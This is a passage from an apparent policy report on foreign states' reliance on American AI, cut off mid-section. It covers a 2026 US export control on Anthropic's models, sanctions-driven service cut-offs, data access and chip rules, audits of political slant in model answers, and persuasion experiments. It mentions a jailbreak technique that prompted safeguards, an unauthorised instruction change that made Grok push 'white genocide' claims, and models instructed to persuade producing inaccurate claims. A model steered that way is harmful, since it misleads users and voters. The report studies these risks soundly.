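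Legion told the court that its harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Any company asking a court to suspend an order has to argue something like this, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. Switching models took some work, though. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their contracts and data rules before sending the same requests to another model, and to look for software that called Fable 5 without their knowledge.

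Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding security holes, so the ban left network defenders with a worse substitute. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and that the order took this away within days. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies cut off, but also says that Anthropic had still been discussing access with it. ENISA therefore probably lost an offer of access rather than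 a tool it was already using.

For the first two weeks, American customers had no more access than foreign ones. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, therefore argues that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, and that the government used the only legal tool available at short notice. That is a plausible account of the motive. But on 26 June the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered these institutions' foreign employees but not, for example, Swedes defending the Swedish government's networks.

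The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to reach Europe, where ENISA began testing it only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The controls had ended by then, so they can't fully explain the delay. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners to admit.

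### The terms of restoration

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and a significant amount of compute to test them.

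Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It does so more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests, which then go to Opus 4.8. Negotiations between Anthropic and the American government therefore left a programmer in Stockholm with a somewhat more restrictive model. This is a documented case of a government influencing what a model will do for foreigners, although it concerned cybersecurity and not political opinion.

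The arrangement also affects who can read users' data. Anthropic was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It must now also report malicious activity to the US government. This is a reasonable requirement for a company whose product can help hackers, but a foreign ministry has no say in what counts as malicious.

### What allies could do about it

Britain asked for an exemption and was told it had "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but this close technical cooperation didn't secure access.

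The European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, insisted that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (China Daily, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). The Commission then negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could no longer restore the service itself.

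President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. He welcomed the recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called the American response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched off access. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced models.

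It is hard to tell whether any of this helped. Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments as the reason for lifting the controls, and American companies had been lobbying too. Many European politicians responded by calling for models of their own. Four months later, though, the Swedish government blocked Claude and ChatGPT over data security and moved its staff to another American product.

### Microsoft, the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

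In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and barred Americans from providing him services. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

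Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court as a whole, although people often describe the incident as Microsoft cutting off the court. The company acknowledges that Khan, the sanctioned official, lost access after it had discussed the matter with the court. Public accounts do not make clear whether Microsoft or the court closed his account. Khan's colleagues kept their email, so the incident shows that sanctions can cut off a single official's access to a hosted service. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German state.

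The second case is Nayara Energy, an Indian company that owns about 8% of the country's oil refining capacity. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, holds 49% of Nayara. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts four days later. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services within about two days.

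India doesn't recognise the EU's sanctions, and Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. An American company had thus applied European law to an Indian refinery, and the cut-off, unusually, stemmed from EU policy. Nayara reduced its output that summer, but mainly because the sanctions deterred shippers and buyers, so the loss of its email accounts explains little of the damage.

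### Satellite images for Ukraine

In early March 2025, after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government platform that distributes commercial satellite images. Maxar, the American company that took many of the images, confirmed the suspension on 7 March. The United States resumed its support after talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, where Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

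This case comes closest to the coercion that Clayton and colleagues model, since Ukraine lost access during a political dispute and regained it when it agreed to something. But Ukraine was also losing weapons and secret intelligence, which probably mattered more than the images. It could still get some images from European companies such as Airbus and Finland's ICEYE. Russian troops retook much of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region that month, but they had already been gaining ground there, so it isn't possible to say how much the missing images contributed.

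Threats are harder to document than suspensions because, if a government gives in to a private threat, there may be no outage to report. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators, in talks about Ukraine's minerals, had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's Starlink service. Elon Musk denied the report, and the service continued.

### Reading data under the CLOUD Act

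In 2013 American investigators got a warrant for a customer's emails on a Microsoft server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant had no force abroad, and won on appeal in 2016. Congress responded with the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule on the case. The act requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

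The act gives a provider a specific right to object if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. Without one, a provider can still ask an American court to weigh the conflict with European law.

In June 2025, Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told the French Senate that he couldn't guarantee French data would be kept from American authorities, but that no such transfer had ever happened. His testimony is therefore evidence of legal exposure, not of an actual loss. But the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because American courts can forbid a provider to tell a customer about a demand. American authorities can also obtain data without using the CLOUD Act, because in 2008 Congress let intelligence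 agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each target.

A government can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key. This works less well for AI, because the model has to process the text in readable form. Some chips can keep data in a protected area that the data centre's operator can't easily inspect, but the government then has to trust the chip's maker and the software around it. Deleting requests quickly also helps, since a provider can't hand over what it no longer has, but Fable 5's 30-day retention rule delays deletion.

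### Chips, weights and remote access

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a rule extending the controls to most of the world. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) explains that, with some exceptions, companies would have needed a licence to supply the chips anywhere except 18 allies, and that most countries would have had a quota. The basic quota came to roughly 50,000 H100 chips per country through 2027.

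The European Commission objected to the list of allies, which divided the EU. Ten members, including Sweden, France and Germany, were on it, and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, were not. A cloud company could have expanded freely in Berlin but would have had to count its chips in Warsaw, even though both cities are in the single market.

The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs implies that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below this threshold. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Poland spent four months expecting a quota that never came into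 force. Some buyers may have delayed or rushed their orders, but the rule itself didn't deprive any country of chips.

Washington has since addressed remote use again. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to Nvidia chips they couldn't import. Because the licence applies to the chips, the government doesn't have to argue that a customer's remote access is itself an export. Data centre owners in third countries may now have to choose between American chips and large Chinese customers.

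The rule could also affect governments that have never bought a chip for a Chinese company. If it slows Moonshot down, a ministry that uses Kimi as a backup will wait longer for the next version.

### Restrictions that developers choose themselves

A developer can refuse customers without a government order. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by entities in countries it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. A firm in Abu Dhabi could therefore lose access to Claude if Chinese entities owned most of it.

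Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, grants no rights to companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier blamed a similar restriction on European regulation, which it called unpredictable. The files are easy to copy, so the licence does little to stop a determined user from running the model, but a European company that obeys the law can't build on it.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, though comparable American organisations had received it. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic didn't explain the decision. It may have been one company's choice, since OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release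 only days earlier.

Such choices are becoming harder to separate from government policy. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and told the government who the first partners were, though it described the limit as a short-term step. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to give the government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. Restricting a system before release also attracts less attention than withdrawing it later, because foreign customers don't lose a service they already use.

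### How often, and at what cost

| Case | Who decided | Notice | Duration | Substitute | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department; Anthropic widened the cut-off to everyone | None for users | About 19 days | Older Claude models, rival models | No reliable estimate |
| Mythos 5 for ENISA, 2026 | Commerce Department, then also Anthropic | None | About three months | Weaker models | No reliable estimate |
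| International Criminal Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | US president, through sanctions | Public sanctions beforehand | No reported return | Proton | No reliable estimate |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Four days after the sanctions | About eight days | Rediff | Not separable from the sanctions |
| Satellite images for Ukraine, 2025 | US government | None reported | Days | European satellites | Not separable from the wider aid pause |
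| Chip and weight rule, 2025 | US Commerce Department | Four months | Main duties never applied | Not needed | No direct loss of chips |
| Mythos 5.1 for Britain's institute, 2026 | Anthropic | Not reported | At least until release | Earlier models | No reliable estimate |

These cases show that a supplier or its government can stop a service to an ally at short notice, but they provide very little evidence of how often this will happen. In the four years since ChatGPT appeared, the US government has publicly cut foreigners off from a frontier model already on the market once. If such orders come at random and at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one every 160 years to one every nine months.

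The real rate of such cases is unlikely to be constant. Anthropic's promise to give the government early access could prevent another sudden withdrawal, because officials can raise objections before the release, or it could make restrictions routine. Published cases are also a skewed sample, because journalists are much more likely to notice when a famous company abruptly cuts off access than when someone quietly fails to renew a licence.

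The best measurements of harm from losing access come from Italy, a dependent state whose own regulator prompted the cut-off. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for evading censorship rose, so many Italians seem to have got round the block.

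But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, used data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. So the effect of even a simple, well-documented cut-off depends on who is using the model and for what.

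In 2023 programmers had used ChatGPT for only a few months and could easily remember how to work without it. A tax office that had relied on AI for five years would find it harder to work without it. If it lost access, its losses could grow as unprocessed returns piled up, or shrink as it installed another model. These cases don't show which would happen, because in none of them did an institution that depended heavily enough on AI lose access for long enough.

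## Experiments and audits on whose views AI answers carry

A slanted answer is harder to notice than a lost service. Researchers look for slants by asking many models the same questions, and they measure the effects by showing different answers to randomly chosen groups of people.

An answer can become slanted in at least three ways. The training data may contain far more text from one side of a dispute, without anyone at the company intending it. A company may set a policy, such as avoiding certain topics, that happens to favour one side. A company or government may also deliberately steer the answers to change what users believe. The cause matters as well as the slant, because a foreign ministry would probably treat an imbalance in the training data as a product defect and deliberate steering as a hostile act.

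### How models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers et al., 2024) compared 19 models from eight countries. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, the same model then read each description and rated the writer's apparent view of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers avoided asking for opinions directly because models answer such questions inconsistently and real users are more likely to ask who somebody is.

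Buyl and colleagues gave each figure tags, such as support for the EU, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags. About 55% of the variation between models and languages lay along a single dimension, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in Western languages were nearer the progressive end.

Answers also differed by the developer's region. Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders than American models answering in English, which were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Because this comparison changes both the model and the language, it measures the difference between what users in Beijing and Boston would read, but not how much of that difference comes from the companies.

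American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Meta's models were closer to Gemini, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's were closer to Grok. A Swedish user can therefore change the slant quite a lot by switching from one American model to another.

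The regional results rest on few models. Only two, Jais and Silma, represent the Arab countries, and they produced the largest regional difference in the study. Silma's developer built it on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, yet Silma sits at the opposite end of the main dimension from Google's Gemini. If Silma is typical, a local developer can change an American model's slant considerably.

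Another weakness is that each model rated its own text, so a loaded word such as "separatist" will go undetected if the model treats it as neutral. The models also date from 2024, although *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the work appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* only recently. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes of the differences, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models.

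### The same question in another language

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated one possible cause, the training data, in six studies. They began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

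Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested their models indirectly. They took 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media and gave the models the first ten words. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. This suggests that their training data included this material.

To test whether such text can cause a slant, Waight and colleagues trained Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 on more of it. When asked in Chinese, a version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered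 that China is a democratic country.

They then put the same political questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, translated into one language and unlabelled, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they did so about half the time, as they would by chance.

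The last study covered 37 countries, including Sweden, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little by language, though those in the national language were sometimes slightly more critical of the government.

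American ownership of a model doesn't guarantee an American slant in every language. China's government influenced the answers of American models without owning or regulating them, and probably without trying to. A government that floods the web with free text can gain this influence more easily than one that leaves its newspapers alone.

But the 37-country comparison uses English answers as the baseline, so it can't detect a slant that is equally strong in English and Swedish. If a model took an American view of trade policy in both languages, the comparison would show no problem for Sweden.

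The results also hold for newer models. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on models from 2026 and found a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much answers in its national language favoured its government. Every current model he tested still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages, and some of its English answers used official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy".

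*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers generally favoured democratic leaders over authoritarian ones, but became more favourable to authoritarian leaders when the questions were in Mandarin.

Territorial disputes are a useful test because each claimant has an official answer. Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch asked models, in the claimants' languages, about 251 disputed territories, and reported in 2024 that the same model often gave conflicting answers in different languages. People on opposite sides of a border could each get an answer that supports their side's claim. This inconsistency is bad for accuracy, but it differs from a single foreign view spreading everywhere.

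DeepSeek's assistant is more consistent on Taiwan. Reporters who tried it in January 2025 found that it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China and refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In this case the answers reflect a published policy, since Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

### Telling data, policy and steering apart

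Once a model can predict text, its developer teaches it to converse, follow instructions and decline some requests, a stage called post-training. Where a developer publishes the weights from before and after this stage, anyone can compare them. In six of seven such pairs from different developers, the model shifted in favour of the developer's own country or region during post-training. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1. The model from Mistral, a French developer, came to favour France only when the questions were in French.

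This points to the developers' choices as a cause, whereas Waight and colleagues' experiment points to the raw training text. Both can be true, because training data can slant a model's answers in one language and post-training can then strengthen or reduce the slant. Neither comparison shows motive. A company might hire local staff to rate answers, and its model might pick up their views without the company intending it.

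Intent to steer an AI's answers is easiest to establish when the steering is clumsy. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI, the American company that makes Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to the assistant's instructions. A few lines of text had changed what users everywhere read about another state. People noticed because the answers were so clearly off topic. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South African land law, it might have lasted much longer.

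Governments can also influence company policy through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A developer may find it cheaper to sell the same compliant model to all its customers, including foreign ministries. Buyl and colleagues warn that such rules are open to political abuse because nobody can define neutrality without taking a political position.

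| Design | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask models from several countries the same question | A difference between models, whatever the cause | Slants that all the models share |
| Ask one model in several languages | Signs of slanted training data in one language | Slants present in every language |
| Train an open-weight model on chosen text | Whether such text can cause a slant | How much of it commercial developers use |
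| Compare a model before and after post-training | The effect of the developer's choices | Whether the developer intended the effect |
| Inspect instructions and company records | Company policy and deliberate steering | Anything the company left out or withheld |
| Have a model persuade volunteers | How far deliberate steering could move opinions | Whether any company is doing it |

A foreign government can run most of these tests itself at modest cost. Inspecting a developer's records is best suited to finding deliberate steering, but to inspect an American developer's records, a foreign government needs the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand them.

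### How assistants report the news

An assistant can also mislead people by misreporting sources, even if it favours no one. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a large test of this by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. In June and July 2025 they rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and how well they separated opinion from fact.

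EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI answers it evaluated. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious faults such as missing or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20%. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in about three quarters of its answers.

The 45% is a poor measure of the extra harm from using AI. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, and their journalists knew which answers came from AI. The study had no comparison group, such as answers written by a busy reporter in the same time. The assistants had also improved since an earlier BBC test, and developers have replaced all the models since 2025.

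The problems occurred in every language and country in the test, which counts against the idea that the assistants work well for Americans and badly for everyone else. A garbled quotation is also not evidence of a foreign political slant. But such errors still matter for self-government, because a Swedish voter who asks what the finance minister said about pensions and gets an invented quotation may hold the minister responsible for something the minister never said.

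In 2025, Kai-Cheng Yang examined more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google search models. Only 9% were to news, and a small number of outlets received much of that share. The outlets leaned left by American standards, and the models rarely cited unreliable ones. This is evidence that the models narrow the range of news sources, but Yang sorted outlets by politics and quality, not by country, so the study does not show how often a Swede reads about Sweden through American reporting.

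Commercial agreements can also affect which sources AI answers cite. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, tested news questions in Britain and reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT cited the *Guardian*, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, in more than half of its answers. It didn't cite the BBC, Britain's largest news organisation, which had blocked OpenAI's software from collecting its pages. The BBC's decision helped cause this omission, which didn't require anyone to intend a political effect.

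### What suggestions do to people's writing

Civil servants use AI to draft text as well as to look things up. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether an American model makes Indians write more like Americans. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared in grey as they typed. The rest wrote without AI. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for leave.

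The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food and Christmas first for the festival. Indians writing about Diwali without AI tended to mention worship and the goddess Laxmi, while those with AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to measure similarity. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. AI also moved Indians' essays towards those Americans wrote without it (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations) more than it moved Americans' essays towards those Indians wrote without it (0.12). Both effects are small.

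A simple classifier trained to predict the writer's country was right about 91% of the time for essays written without AI and 84% for those written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy dropped from 83% to 60%. The email result is the most relevant to a ministry because an email to a boss doesn't mention festivals or food, so the change must be in how people wrote.

AI also saved the Indians about 35% of their time and the Americans 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Indians accepted more suggestions to get this benefit, and about half of their final text came from the model.

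The experiment had only 118 participants, and some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. The similarity test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent observations, although each person's essays appear in many pairs, so it overstates the statistical certainty. Among the Indian participants, 13 of 24 (54%) chose an Indian public figure without AI and 16 of 36 (44%) did with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. The experiment had no follow-up, so it didn't test whether people kept the new style once the suggestions stopped.

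The bias in the suggestions was unintended, since the researchers asked GPT-4o only for short completions. Agarwal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others that tested deliberate steering in the same kind of tool. People wrote with a model that favoured one side of an issue, and their own views moved towards that side.

### How far a conversation can move opinions

The largest persuasion experiments appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Control groups had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted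 nine minutes.

On average, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o effect remained.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate ones.

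OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Both versions had the same name and probably the same size, so a developer can make politically important changes to a service through an ordinary update. A foreign government that depends on the model and had tested the old version would have to test again.

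Hackenburg and colleagues also took a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop and trained a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o. A hostile state therefore doesn't need a frontier model to produce persuasive messages. The American companies' advantage is that people already ask their assistants questions.

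In the *Nature* experiments on real elections, by Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and others, more than 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talked with a model that supported one of the two main candidates in their country. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These are points on a preference scale from 0 to 100, not percentages of voters who changed sides.

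The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large. When the researchers stopped the models from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect lasted a month. The researchers used American models, including GPT-4o (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025), and China's DeepSeek, so the models were foreign to the Polish and Canadian voters. But the researchers chose which candidate each model supported, so the experiments measure what a foreign supplier could do and provide no evidence that one has tried.

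In all three countries, models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though nobody had requested this slant and the models had instructions to stick to facts.

Lin and colleagues' American effect was roughly four times that of earlier political advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which casts doubt on this sort of comparison, randomly assigned 5,267 people to a placebo, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a human campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, on immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The chatbot and the video were equally persuasive. Paid volunteers pay attention to whatever a survey gives them, so an advertisement may do much better in a survey than on television. Some of the fourfold difference could therefore come from the setting rather than from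 AI.

AI does seem to be more persuasive than people at the same task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert persuaders with large incentives to win, including elite debaters. The study covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. This is compatible with the video result, because a professional video differs from a debater's typed messages.

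Changing a rating on a survey takes no effort, so people who do it might not act any differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults and found that conversations with AI also led people to act, for example by signing petitions. Voting is harder to influence, however, and none of these experiments measured how anyone voted.

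The larger difference between the experiments and everyday use is that the models in the experiments were instructed to persuade. A model summarizing fishing quotas for a civil servant has no such instruction, and any slant in its answer is probably much weaker. But the civil servant may ask thousands of questions over several years and, unlike many of the volunteers, has no reason to expect persuasion. Nobody has measured whether weak slants add up over that time or whether people learn to correct for them.

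### Switching models, changing the prompt and trusting the press

People who think the danger is exaggerated point out that users can switch models. The variety that Buyl and colleagues found supports them, and Buyl and colleagues want regulators to prevent monopolies because they value that variety. But switching only helps if the user suspects a slant, and an employee whose computer redirects every request to Copilot can't easily switch. Switching between American models also won't remove any slant they share.

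Users can also ask the same model for another view. GPT-4o, for example, argued for both sides in the election experiments. A ministry could require every summary to include the strongest objections from each affected group. This would help with known disagreements, but it wouldn't reveal an issue that the model left out and the official reading the summary didn't know about.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they believed it was politically biased. Such distrust should limit crude propaganda from a company with a known agenda. But ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so distrust can also lead people to keep mistaken beliefs.

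National media are slanted too, and a foreign model may be better. In a country where the government scripts the news, an American model that answers in English may give citizens information their own newspapers leave out. The government would lose some control over opinion, and citizens would be better able to judge it. Such a government's complaint about lost sovereignty deserves less sympathy than a democracy's.

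Loeber argues in *Sovereignty in the Age of LLMs* that voters give a democratic government its authority, so if they all get their views from one foreign model, its owner influences the source of that authority. He compares an answer that begins with "the main causes" of the Second World War to one that begins with "the mainstream theories about the causes". The second implies that the causes are unsettled, and no ordinary safety test would flag it. Loeber concludes that a country needs to train its own model rather than rely on a foreign open-weight one, which may contain slants nobody can find.

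His example is plausible, but he doesn't test whether such wording changes anyone's mind. The argument also assumes that people will rely almost entirely on one or a few models. If a Swede reads a newspaper, argues with colleagues and uses two assistants, each source has less influence. A domestic model would also have a slant, and its owner might be the government that voters are supposed to judge. A commenter on the essay suggests systems that make it easy to swap models and compare their answers. This would be much cheaper than training a new model and would at least expose the differences.

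### From answers to government decisions

No study seems to have linked a foreign model's answers to a change in any state's policy. The audits examine the text of models' answers, and the experiments measure the writing, opinions and small political acts of individuals. A government's decision also depends on ministers, parties, budgets and events, so a model might influence a draft without affecting the final law.

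The missing experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. A ministry could give officials the same forty-page submission and randomly assign them a summary from an American, Chinese or European model, or one by a human colleague. It could then compare what they recommend. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

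n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.22, the size of the Indian writers' shift towards American style, would take about 324 officials per group, or roughly 1,300 across all four. A large ministry could run a study this size, and several EU governments could run one together. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

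## Usage data and surveys on reliance on American AI for information

A slant in ChatGPT's answers could now reach more than 1.2 billion people a week. OpenAI reported that user count in late 2026 and said over 100 million of those users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The company had reported 900 million weekly users in February.

OpenAI releases only scattered figures for individual countries. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, about a ninth of its total at the time. The best figure for the EU comes from a European law that requires large online services to publish their user numbers. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, or about 27% of the population, up from 41.3 million in the previous six months.

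Google probably reaches even more people with AI. Its AI Overviews, AI-written answers that appear above the search results, had over 2 billion monthly users by July 2025. Most of these people searched Google as usual and were shown the answers without having chosen to use AI.

Google's share of the search market is about 90% worldwide, according to the web analytics company StatCounter. But StatCounter counts visits that reach websites from search engines, so it misses questions that people resolve without clicking a link. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handles about 20% as many search-type queries as Google, according to 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026). If he is right, Google handles about 83% of the two companies' combined total. Fry has an interest in reporting a high number, and OpenAI decides what counts as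 a search, but both companies are American whatever the true split.

### Use by country

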